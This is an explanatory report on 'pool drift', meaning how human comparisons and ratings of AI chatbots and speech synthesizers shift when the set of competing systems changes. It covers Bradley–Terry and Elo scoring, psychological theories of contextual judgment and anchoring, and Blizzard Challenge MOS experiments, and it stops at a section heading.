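# How Human Comparisons of AI Models Shift When the Set of Models Changes

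## What is being compared when people judge AI models, and what is pool drift?

Human evaluation of an AI model means asking people how good its answers are. Developers, buyers and researchers use it when they have no answer key, as with essays, advice or web page design. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish. The judges, usually called raters, often see answers from several models, and an evaluator turns their verdicts into one score per model. That score depends on the model's answers and on the raters, and it can also depend on which other models were included.

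In January, testers compare a hypothetical chatbot, which its developer has stopped changing, with two weaker chatbots. Raters prefer its answers 70% of the time against one and 60% against the other, and the testers publish the average, 65%. In June, two stronger chatbots join the test, and raters prefer the old chatbot only 30% and 20% of the time against them. Its average over four opponents is now 45%. Someone who sees only the published average sees a twenty-point fall, even though the old chatbot still gives the same answers and raters still prefer them to those of the two original rivals at the same rates.

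People disagree about whether such a fall means the model got worse. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, made by the programmer mayerwin in May 2026, charts the scores of leading companies' best models on Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous answers. Its stated purpose was to expose companies that quietly degrade their models after launch, and its guide for readers equates a downward slope between releases with degradation. In the forum discussion that mayerwin opened, one commenter objected that an unchanged model is bound to lose points as better models enter. Another thought that this depends on whether the scale is tied to one fixed model. Settling the dispute requires knowing what raters record and how evaluators compute a score from it.

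### Three ways of collecting judgments

In an absolute rating, the rater gives one output a number or label, such as 7 out of 10 or "acceptable". The rating reflects how the output compares with an unwritten standard the rater has in mind at that moment. Two raters who think equally well of an answer may give it a 6 and an 8, and the same rater may use the scale differently six months later.

Comparing two answers side by side requires less of a judge than grading each one. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because it is difficult to get a large, varied crowd to grade by one consistent standard. A vote ranks the two answers but doesn't measure how good either one is, so both could be excellent or both useless.

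Arena partly fills that gap with two more buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". The second records an absolute judgment within a comparative format, since a voter can reject both answers only by judging them against some standard of acceptability. Evaluators usually lose this information when they compute the scores. *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which experts compare research ideas written by AI models, counts both "tie" and "both bad" votes as draws in its main ranking, though it also reports an analysis that treats them separately.

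The third method is to check an output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench does this for 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics that physicians wrote. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists a legal test in which three judges check each document criterion by criterion. A rubric shows which listed requirements an output met, but it misses qualities that nobody thought to list. The legal test guards against one such gap by giving no credit to a document that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every criterion.

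The same pair of answers can get different results under the three methods. Suppose two answers to a question about a child's fever both give the right dose, but only one explains when to call a doctor. A rater who scores them on separate days might give both a 7. A side-by-side voter would notice the missing advice and choose the fuller answer. A checker with a five-point rubric might find that one answer meets four criteria and the fuller one meets all five.

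### From votes to scores

Side-by-side votes arrive as thousands of separate results, and a ranking needs one number per model. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor *i* a single strength, b_i, and lets the difference between two strengths fix the chance that one beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

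Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, commonly counting a tie as half a win for each side. In this fit, a win over a strong opponent adds more to a model's strength than a win over a weak one, whereas a plain win rate counts all wins equally, as *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, points out.

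Most evaluators then convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

Elo score of i = C + (400 / ln 10) × b_i, or about C + 173.7 × b_i

On this scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, a 200-point lead to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. The constant C is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between scores or the predicted win rates. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) sets C to 1500. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French voting site, sets the average model's score to 1000, and *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) assigns 1000 to one of its own models. A score of 1250 on one of these scales therefore has no particular relation to a score of 1250 on another.

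The name "Elo" also covers an older procedure. In chess, organisers update a player's rating after each game according to the gap between the expected and actual result, so recent games count for more, which suits players who improve or decline. In its *Chatbot Arena* update of late 2023, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explained that it was giving up this procedure because it had the complete record of votes and expected most models to stay the same. Under Bradley–Terry, the order of the votes makes no difference. The "Elo score" on an AI leaderboard is now often a Bradley–Terry strength converted to the chess rating scale.

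### The pool, and three ways a rating can move with it

In this report, the pool is the set of models or outputs that people judge together or compare with one another, not the group of raters. It can mean the outputs a rater sees, perhaps two at a time, or all the models whose results are used to calculate the scores, which may number in the hundreds. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that votes on retired models still help estimate the scores of current ones, even though the retired models are no longer listed.

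Pools of models change quickly. Arena added five models to its text leaderboard on 25 September 2026 alone. This report uses "pool drift", which is not an established term, to mean a change over time in which models are in the pool and the resulting change in what a rating means. Ratings can move in three ways as the pool changes, and each calls for a different response.

A judgment shift is a change in the rater, who gives the same output a different verdict because the other outputs they see have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers a simple picture of this, in which a voter has a threshold of acceptable quality, rejects both answers if neither reaches it, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose a voter sees two saved answers as worth 5 and 6 out of ten and has a threshold of 5.5. The voter picks the second answer. After some weeks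 of seeing stronger models, the voter's threshold has risen to 6.5, and they now vote "both are bad" on the same two answers. They would still put the answers in the same order if forced to choose.

In a scoring shift, a model's computed score changes even though raters' verdicts on each pair of models stay the same, because evaluators have added or removed other models or sampled them differently. The chatbot that fell from 65% to 45% is an example. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard of human votes, uses a related measure, which is the expected number of points a model would earn if it were compared once with every other model. The maximum is 26 in a pool of 27. If a strong model replaces a weak one in that pool, every remaining model's expected total falls.

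The order of two models can also change. In this invented example, M and N are equally matched, W is a weak model, and S is a strong model that joins later. The percentages are win rates.

| | Against each other | Against W | Average before S joins | Against S | Average after S joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 50% | 90% | 70% | 20% | 53% |
| N | 50% | 80% | 65% | 40% | 57% |

M leads before S arrives and N leads afterwards, although no pairwise win rate has changed. Bradley–Terry scores reverse too. Suppose every pair receives the same number of votes, S beats W 95% of the time, and the evaluator fixes W at 1000 Elo points. Before S joins, M scores about 1316 and N about 1288. Afterwards, M drops to about 1301 and N rises to about 1322. M and N each win half of their comparisons with each other, which implies equal strengths, but their win rates against W and S differ. One strength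 per model cannot reproduce all of those rates, so the fit is a compromise that depends on which comparisons are included. If one strength per model had described the voters' choices exactly, adding S would not have changed the gap between M and N, apart from sampling noise.

So neither commenter on the Arena chart was quite right. An unchanged model can lose points on a scale tied to a fixed model, as M does, or gain points when a stronger model joins, as N does.

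An origin shift is harmless by comparison. Someone redefines the zero point, and all scores move by the same amount. If three models score 1000, 1100 and 1150 and the evaluator adds 600 to each, their scores become 1600, 1700 and 1750. The second model still leads the first by 100 points and still wins about 64% of their meetings. Pure origin shifts are less common in practice than in theory. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) re-baselined the Elo scale of its test of professional work to human performance. The work of human experts now scores roughly 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* entry. But the test itself also changed to a new version, so subtracting a constant from the new scores would not necessarily recover the old ones.

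An evaluator with access to the raw data can often tell these three shifts apart. If every gap between models is unchanged, the origin has moved. If the gaps have changed, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with only the models from the earlier pool, and a return to the earlier gaps suggests a scoring shift. To detect a judgment shift, the evaluator needs raters to judge the same saved outputs again alongside different ones.

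### Two meanings of "anchor"

Psychologists and leaderboard operators use the word "anchoring" to mean different things. In psychology, the anchoring effect is a bias in which a value or example someone saw earlier influences their later judgment. A rater who has just read a sample answer with a mark of 9 might give the next answer an 8 when they would otherwise have given it a 7. The rater doesn't choose this and may not notice it.

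An anchor is a model or output that a leaderboard operator holds fixed so that other ratings can be read against it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) describes anchoring as giving one model a set score and deriving all the others from it. LMArena kept Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1114. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 1600 to a DeepSeek model. An anchor can also be a group of models. *JP-TL-Bench* compares each new candidate with the same 20 models and reuses the stored verdicts among those 20, so that one candidate's score does not depend on other candidates.

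LMArena wrote that its fixed model makes scores comparable across periods. This is true of the scale's zero point, but other models' scores can still move, as M's and N's did while W stayed at 1000. Fixing a model's score also doesn't keep the raters' standards fixed. Both senses of "anchor" can apply in one experiment. An evaluator who shows raters a reference answer beside every new one has supplied an anchor in the second sense and may well have caused anchoring in the first.

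### Other reasons for a rating to move

A model's score may fall because the model itself has changed. Companies can alter a hosted model without notice, as LMSYS warned, and a name can pass from one version to another. In March 2026, for example, Arena gave an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image a dated name and used the undated name for the latest version. Studying pool drift therefore requires models that cannot change. Chen and colleagues use only dated versions that the vendor promises not to alter and models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public and fixed. Even then, the company running the model can change the model's instructions or the permitted length of its answers, so it is safer still to use saved answers.

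The voters may have changed for reasons unrelated to the pool. They may have grown tired or become stricter, or different people may have replaced them. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, voters who pay less attention pick the weaker model by accident more often, so the stronger model's share of the decisive votes moves towards one half. Stricter voters reject both answers more often, but there is no particular reason for their preferences between the two to change. New voters can raise the rejection rate without any individual becoming stricter, and only records that follow the same people over time can rule that out.

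When a rater becomes stricter, the change may or may not be part of pool drift. It is a judgment shift if the rater became stricter after seeing better models in the test, but not if the rater's employer issued tougher instructions, and the votes may look identical in both cases. Many raters also use AI models in their daily lives, which may make them stricter too, but a test's records rarely show this use.

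Changes to the questions or the method can also shift scores. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a second part of its site, where people tend to ask longer and harder questions. It warned that scores might change slightly as it added older votes of the same kind.

A case from 2023 shows how hard these explanations can be to separate. When LMSYS first scored two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, the March version scored about 50 points higher than the June version that had replaced it. LMSYS saw three possible reasons. Visitors might have changed their questions or voting habits over the summer. The comparison might have been unfair because the March version was no longer on the site when several newer models were added, so visitors never compared it with them. Or visitors might really have preferred the March version. LMSYS could not tell which explanation was right from the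 stored votes, so it put the March version back online to collect new ones, including votes comparing it directly with the June version.

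## Why do people judge a thing against the others they have just seen?

People's judgments of things other than AI models also shift with the set being compared. In experiments, people call the same square large when most of the other squares are smaller and small when most are larger. Psychologists disagree about what people use as the standard of comparison. It might be the average of everything they have seen, the range from lowest to highest, the item just before, or a number they happen to have in mind.

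### Averages, ranges and ranks

The American psychologist Harry Helson proposed the average. In his theory of adaptation level, which he set out in 1947 and at book length in 1964, people who meet a series of items form a running average of them, and this average becomes their neutral point. They call an item heavy if it lies above that point and light if it lies below. Helson also gave some weight to the background and to experience from before the experiment. In its simplest form, which Pollock gives in the informal notes *Theories of contextual judgement*, the theory is a function of two quantities:

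J = f(x, C̄)

Here x is the value of the item and C̄ is the average value of the items before it. The judgment J rises with x and falls as C̄ rises, so someone who has been lifting heavy boxes finds a medium one light. Psychologists call this shift away from earlier items "contrast."

An average leaves out a good deal. The sets {4, 5, 6} and {0, 5, 6, 9} both average 5, but a 6 is the highest item in one and well short of the highest in the other. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, uses the item's position between the two extremes and its rank among the others:

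J = wR + (1 − w)F

- R, the range value, is (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest). It is 0 for the lowest item in the pool and 1 for the highest.
- F, the frequency value, is (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of items and the lowest has rank 1. It is the share of the other items that rank below this one.
- w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 1 only the range value matters, and at w = 0 only rank does.

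The two values correspond to two habits people have with rating scales. People tend to divide the range of items into equal sections, one per category, and they also tend to use every category about equally often. These habits conflict when the items bunch together. If a teacher has twenty weak essays and two excellent ones, the first habit would give nearly all the weak ones the bottom grade, while the second would spread them over several grades. In Parducci's theory, the actual rating is a compromise between the two habits.

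Suppose raters judge how harmful a chatbot's responses are on a scale from 1 to 5. Each response has a true severity between 0 and 10, the rating is 1 + 4J, and w = 0.5. Consider a response of severity 4. In the pool {0, 2, 4, 8, 10}, R is 4/10 = 0.4. The response ranks third of five, so F is 2/4 = 0.5. J is then 0.45, and the rating is 2.8. In the milder pool {0, 1, 2, 4, 5}, R is 4/5 = 0.8. The response now ranks fourth from the mildest, so F is 3/4 = 0.75. J is then 0.775, and the rating is 4.1. The same response moves from just below the middle of the scale to near the top because the other responses in the pool are milder.

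The same arithmetic gives a rating for every response in the two pools:

| Place in the pool | Severity, first pool | Severity, milder pool | Predicted rating in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Highest | 10 | 5 | 5.0 |

The two columns of ratings would be identical, even though every response in the milder pool except the harmless one is half as severe as its counterpart. Someone who saw only the ratings could not tell which pool was worse.

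Asking raters to ignore the rest of the pool may not help. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, cite a 1968 experiment by Parducci in which people judged how serious moral transgressions were. Their judgments depended on the other transgressions in the set, even though they were explicitly told to disregard them.

Adaptation-level theory also predicts that the response of severity 4 will seem worse in the milder pool, because the average there is 2.4 instead of 4.8. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter needs pools with equal averages. The pools {0, 4, 5, 6, 10} and {0, 2, 4, 9, 10} both average 5 and run from 0 to 10. If only the average mattered, a 4 would get the same rating in each. Range-frequency theory with w = 0.5 predicts a rating of 2.3 in the first pool and 2.8 in the second, because the 4 outranks one item in the first and two in the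 second.

In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) tested six theories, including adaptation level, by asking people how satisfied they would be with a salary and varying what others earned for the same work. They report that only range-frequency theory consistently explained all their results. They also found that the context people used appeared to differ with their own full-time incomes. People seem to have included salaries they knew from life in the comparison, so raters can draw on more comparisons than an experimenter supplies. But people readily compare their salaries with those of colleagues, and range-frequency theory may fit less well where they have firmer standards of their own.

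### Judging against the last item

A rater would need to know the whole pool to apply Parducci's formula exactly. The British psychologist Donald Laming thinks people work with much less information. In *Relativity in Human Judgment*, Laming (2025) writes that he came to believe there is "no absolute judgment; all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". In a long series of similar judgments, people mostly compare each item with the one just before it.

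Laming's case starts from the puzzle that people are much better at comparing tones than at identifying them. In a 1952 experiment by Irwin Pollack, listeners heard one tone at a time, about 25 seconds apart, and tried to name it by its number in a set. The sets had 2 to 14 tones, spread between 100 and 8,000 hertz, and Pollack told the listeners the right answer after each attempt. They made no mistakes with up to four tones, but with larger sets errors rose so quickly that performance levelled off at the equivalent of five tones identified perfectly. Yet when people hear two tones as a pair and say which is higher, they can distinguish roughly 2,000 steps over the same range. This difference is hard to explain if listeners have a reliable internal scale of pitch.

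*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) turned the idea into a model that could reproduce such results. The model identifies each tone using only its difference from the last tone and the correct answer for the last tone. It has no long-term memory of how high or loud each tone is. If the last tone was number 6 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the model's answer is 8.

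The model also accounts for why listeners place a tone too near the one just before it and too far from the one before that. It assumes that a little of the previous difference carries over into the current one. Suppose the last three tones are numbers 3, 7 and 6, a rise of four followed by a fall of one. If a tenth of the rise carries over, the fall feels like 0.6 instead of 1, and the listener places the last tone at 6.4, too near 7 and too far from 3.

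Listeners do make errors like this. Laming describes a 1968 experiment by Holland and Lockhead in which three people identified ten levels of loudness in random order. Their answers moved towards the previous tone, which psychologists call assimilation, and away from earlier tones, up to about five trials back. In 1977 Jesteadt, Luce and Green examined estimates of loudness with a method that separated each trial's own contribution, and found that almost nothing before the previous trial mattered. Laming reconciles the two results by supposing that one trial affects the next, which in turn affects the one after.

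Other psychologists dispute how far relative judgment goes. Some rival models assume that people compare a tone with stored examples, and *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) presents evidence against the idea that people identify each tone by comparing it with the one before. *Absolute Identification is Relative*, which defends the relative model, reports that the model fits better when it sometimes uses the item from two trials back as its reference. Laming also makes exceptions for colours and angles. People can identify more than five of either, which he attributes to natural reference points within those scales. The evidence is strong that recent items influence judgments, but weaker that people have no other basis for them.

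### Numbers as anchors

A number people have just seen can also sway their judgment, even when it is unrelated to what they are judging. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

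The starting point can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The students seem to have extrapolated from their first few multiplications, which yield a bigger number in the descending version. Both groups fell far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

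Tversky and Kahneman defined anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from a value and don't move far enough away from it. In one later version, people try values further and further from the anchor until one seems plausible, so they stop at the end of the plausible range nearest the anchor. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes part of the effect to a reluctance to make adjustments that seem extreme. Other researchers think that considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* lists several more possible explanations. Psychologists can produce the effect easily but still have no complete explanation of it.

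### When to expect contrast and when assimilation

Anchoring is a form of assimilation, whereas adaptation-level and range-frequency theory mostly predict contrast. Matthews and Stewart used chairs to show that assimilation and contrast can occur together, even in judgments of ordinary objects. They chose a complex object because people remember pure tones poorly but can recognise thousands of complex objects, and so might judge complex objects by steadier standards.

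Twenty-five staff and students at the University of Warwick each saw photographs of 100 Ikea chairs, one at a time and in a random order. The real prices ran from £6.49 to £489. Participants typed in what they thought each chair cost and never learned the answer. For each person, the researchers then estimated how far a judgment depended on three things: the chair's real price, the real price of the chair before it, and the person's estimate for that earlier chair. They took logarithms of all the prices, so the results translate into percentages:

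| If this doubles, with the other two unchanged | Average coefficient | Change in the current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real price of the current chair | +0.512 | about 43% higher |
| Person's estimate for the previous chair | +0.163 | about 12% higher |
| Real price of the previous chair | −0.034 | about 2% lower |

People's estimates therefore shifted towards their own previous answer and slightly away from the previous chair's real price. The first effect was fairly consistent, with a positive coefficient for 23 of the 25 participants. The second was much less consistent. Its coefficient was negative for 19 participants and statistically significant on its own for only two of them, although the group average was significant. Neither effect was large. The chair's own price accounted for about 49% of the variation in a typical person's estimates, and the previous trial for about 4% more.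 Chairs two places back had no reliable effect.

The coefficients also help explain why researchers can report opposite effects of the previous item. A more expensive chair slightly lowers the next estimate directly, but it also raises the person's estimate for that chair, which pulls the next estimate up. Based on the average figures, doubling the previous chair's price would raise the next estimate by 3 or 4% overall. An analysis that ignores the previous answer would therefore show slight assimilation to the previous chair, while one that holds that answer constant shows contrast.

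The apparent pull towards the previous answer may have another cause. The researchers randomised the order of the chairs, but they could not assign people's answers. Someone who gradually drifted towards higher prices would also give similar estimates for consecutive chairs, even if no answer affected the next.

In further experiments with other products, Matthews and Stewart told some participants the real price after each estimate. Those participants' previous estimates then had less effect on their next ones, and a higher previous real price now raised the next estimate (assimilation) instead of lowering it (contrast). A natural reading is that people still started from the last price they had in mind, which was now the correct price instead of their own guess.

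Contrast is therefore most likely when people judge a new item by where it falls among the others. Assimilation is most likely when they carry over a number from the last item or from elsewhere, and it grows when the item is hard to make out. In a line-length experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe, people's answers moved further towards the previous line when the lines were dimmer and shown for less time. Assimilation also depends on how similar the items are. In the loudness data that Laming reviews, successive answers were most alike when successive tones were close in loudness.

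Both influences can affect someone rating harmful responses at the same time. After an hour of mild responses, a moderate one looks severe. But if the rater has just typed a 2, the next rating may be a little lower than it would have been after a 4. Giving each rater a different random order roughly averages out the influence of the preceding item across responses. It doesn't remove the effect of a mild pool, because every rater sees the same pool.

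### Has the impression changed, or only the number?

When the rating of the response of severity 4 moves from 2.8 to 4.1, the rater may find the response more harmful than before, or may have changed only what the numbers on the scale mean to them. Psychologists separate these possibilities by dividing a judgment into two steps, in which a person forms an impression and then turns it into an answer. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) call the rule for the second step the judgment function. Researchers usually assume that this function is monotonic, meaning that a stronger impression never gets a lower answer, and past work had shown that it depends on the whole distribution of items.

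Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon placed anchoring in the second step. In their 2012 scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the object. Suppose someone has just thought about a 20-kilogram dog and must now guess the weight of a giraffe. 500 kilograms sounds enormous next to 20, so it seems a fitting answer for an enormous animal. Without the dog, the same person might have pictured the same giraffe and said 800. Frederick and Mochon held that this happens even with objective units such as pounds and calories. In their experiments, an earlier number changed people's later answers on the same scale but not their answers to related questions on similar scales. If the impression itself had changed, those other answers should have changed too.

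*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports a problem for this theory. Its participants considered an anchor, answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale, and only then gave their estimate. If each number people think about distorts the scale, the latest one should have had a marked effect on the estimate. It had little effect, and the original anchor still influenced the estimate. Frederick and Mochon had themselves argued in *Anchoring in sequential judgments* (2013) that anchoring requires narrower conditions than some theories imply and broader conditions than others imply. Scale distortion may therefore explain only some cases of anchoring.

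The same dispute arises over the effects of a pool, and some of these effects can also be explained without a change of impression. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, asked people to evaluate imaginary students from their scores on two exams. When most of the total scores were low, a better result on one exam made less difference to the ratings of students who had done well on the other. When most totals were high, it made more difference. Range-frequency theory predicts this reversal from rank alone. Where most totals are low, a few extra marks move a weak student past many others and a strong student past hardly any. Where most totals are high, the opposite holds. People could therefore have added the two scores in the same way throughout and changed only how they used the rating scale.

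This stretching also occurs when people aren't limited to a few fixed categories. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (1982), Mellers and Birnbaum had people judge the darkness of dot patterns, either by category or by choosing numbers in proportion to how dark the patterns looked. Changing how the patterns were spaced in darkness affected both kinds of answer similarly.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* provides evidence that people's impressions also change, not just their use of rating categories. Its experiments used colours between blue and another category. When the researchers changed how often blue appeared, people moved the boundary of what they called blue, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. People may have changed only how they used the word, so in another task the researchers asked only how similar the colours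 were, and used the answers to place the colours on a map. Some participants saw equal numbers from the two categories, and others saw 90% from one. The distances on the map differed between the groups, which a new use of the word "blue" cannot easily explain. However, similarity is itself a judgment, so the result does not prove that the colours looked different.

Separating effects on perception from effects on decisions in a sequence of judgments requires a special design, because the previous item and its correct category normally go together. Jones, Love and Maddox let any item belong to any category with some probability. They could then vary the previous item's category while holding the item constant to isolate an effect on decisions, or vary the item while holding its category constant to isolate an effect on perception.

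The answer matters to anyone who wants to repair old ratings by rescaling them. If only the judgment function has changed, and it is monotonic, the original impressions are still there behind the numbers. Items that appear in both pools show how to convert one set of ratings into the other. In the harm example, responses of severity 0, 2 and 4 appear in both:

| Severity | Rating in the milder pool | Rating in the first pool |
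|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

A curve through the three points would convert the ratings, but subtracting a constant would not, because the gaps between the columns are 0, 0.9 and 1.3. Raters gave the response of severity 1 a 1.9 in the milder pool, which is halfway between the first two points and converts to about 1.5. But the response of severity 5 lies above every shared item, so its converted rating is a guess. And if raters may use only whole numbers, two responses that both get a 5 will stay tied after any conversion.

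If people's impressions have changed so that everything seems worse in the same orderly way, a conversion curve would still predict the ratings they would have given in the other pool, but the converted numbers would no longer describe what they think now. A curve can fail when the change affects some items and not others. Suppose two essays used to get a 3, one for its clear argument and one for its lively style. After reading many lively essays, a reader becomes harder to impress with style, and now gives the first essay a 3 and the second a 2. No single curve can turn one old number into two new ones, or undo a change in which of two essays the reader prefers. Choice experiments show such reversals in decoy effects, where adding a third option changes which of two others people choose.

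Evaluators need repeat judgments of the same items in both pools to detect a judgment shift, and they can use the same data to check whether rescaling could restore the old ratings. If the items' order changes between the pools by more than chance would explain, rescaling cannot restore them. If the order stays the same, rescaling may work, although the raters' impressions may still have changed.

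## How far do ratings of the same system move when its competitors change?

The best evidence on machine output comes from synthetic speech, where ratings of the same recordings have fallen by a full point on a five-point scale after the other recordings in the test changed. Speech researchers can measure this well because they keep old recordings and usually ask for absolute ratings, in which a listener scores one clip at a time from 1 to 5. The average over clips and listeners is the system's mean opinion score, or MOS.

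The organisers of the Blizzard Challenge, a yearly comparison of speech synthesizers, suspected that listeners' scores were relative. King and Karaiskos (2009) wrote in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* that listeners in effect fit the scale to the range of systems they hear. Recordings of natural speech can anchor the top of the scale, but only the other systems in the test anchor the rest. When one team withdrew after the listening test, the organisers kept its results under the name "ANON" because nobody could interpret the other scores properly without them. They also advised against comparing scores across years because the sentences, listeners and systems all changed.

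### Narrowing the pool to the best voices

Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, put many years of recordings into one test. Each of 304 Japanese listeners rated one clip from each of 187 systems, counting natural speech. Within each past challenge, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.91 or higher, so the order of the systems was largely the same. The scores themselves did change, and in one challenge the typical difference between a system's old and new score was 0.77 points.

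Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, used this test as the baseline for an experiment with smaller pools of systems. They ranked the 187 systems by score and ran four new tests with the top 93, 46, 23 and 11, reusing 32 of the 38 clips from each system. Each listener took part in only one test and heard about 180 clips, because the researchers played each listener twice as many clips per system whenever they halved the number of systems.

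| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall from baseline score | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with baseline, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (baseline) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

A system from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge fell the most, by 1.28 points. It had scored 4.12 in the baseline test, the best result for any synthetic voice from its year. In the pool of 11 it came last, with about 2.84. On the listeners' rating scale, it went from slightly better than "good" to slightly worse than "fair".

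Most systems moved less than this. The big falls were near the bottom of each pool, and the best systems stayed roughly where they were. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for a professional speaker's natural recordings. In the baseline test, nobody gave a 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to range-equalizing bias, the tendency of raters to use the whole scale however similar the items are. Range-frequency theory would also predict that the lowest items in a narrowed pool fall the most.

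Listeners distinguished good systems better in the narrower tests. Of the 55 possible pairs among 11 systems, only 2 showed a statistically significant difference in the baseline test, compared with 25 in each of the tests with 23 and 11 systems. A listener who has to rate both crude robotic voices and natural speech on a five-point scale has few points left to mark small differences between good voices.

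Extra ratings alone cannot explain the improvement, because the test with 93 systems still found 11 differences with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the baseline. The count for the smallest test needs more caution because its 24 listeners each rated 16 clips from every system. One person's dislike of a particular voice therefore counted 16 times, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

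The rank correlation fell because systems that the baseline test had not clearly separated swapped places. A value of 1 would mean that the top 11 kept their baseline order exactly, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The baseline test had found a clear difference in only two pairs of these systems, and both pairs kept their order. Cooper and Yamagishi found no case of listeners reversing a preference that the baseline had firmly established.

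### How much of the fall comes from the pool?

The baseline listeners were Japanese, while the listeners in the four new tests were native English speakers, so a system could have lost points because English speakers notice different faults. Earlier work had found that the two groups' scores correlate strongly, but two groups can rank systems in the same order even if one gives lower scores overall.

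Choosing systems by their baseline scores also produces some decline, because a few of them will have scored well by luck. This matters less, because if individual ratings vary by about one point, the average of 304 ratings has a chance error of only about 0.06.

Comparing two of the new tests avoids the difference in language, because both used native English speakers. The 2011 system was 0.89 points below its baseline in the pool of 23 and 1.28 below in the pool of 11. The further drop of 0.39 is a more cautious estimate of how much changing the pool affected this system's rating. Some of the first 0.89 is probably due to the pool too, but the experiment cannot show how much.

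A separate experiment found a drop of similar size after adding strong systems instead of removing weak ones. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, took the best representative of each of three older technologies from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and tested them beside four modern neural-network systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than in 2013. They kept their order, according to Cooper and Yamagishi, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

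Nine years had passed, and listeners in 2022 may have been used to better voices from their phones. A 2024 follow-up by the same three researchers makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In four further experiments, the scores were sensitive to the presence of both worse and better systems, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, published by ADAPT, the Irish research centre to which two of the three belong.

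Removing weak systems and adding strong ones can both lower a middling system's score, but they affect the gaps between systems differently. Removing weak systems leaves listeners more of the scale for the good systems that remain, so the gaps between those systems widen. Adding strong systems leaves a smaller part of the scale for the older ones, so their gaps shrink. AI developers make both changes at once when they retire old models and release better ones.

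Scores for the speech system Tacotron 2 show how this could mislead a reader. It was rated 4.53 for naturalness in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study, which could suggest that the system got worse. Cooper and Yamagishi stress that the three tests had different listeners, sentences and training data, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to stronger competitors.

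Cooper and Yamagishi argue that listeners kept some absolute sense of quality, because even those who heard only good systems chose high ratings more often than low ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because five of the top 11 "systems" were natural speech. Much of that pool was therefore near the top of its own range, and a listener who judged purely by comparison would also have given many high ratings. The worst system's average of about 2.8 is somewhat better evidence, since pure comparison would push its clips towards 1, but some of its clips may have been better than some of its rivals' clips.

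### The previous item, the same screen and the whole pool

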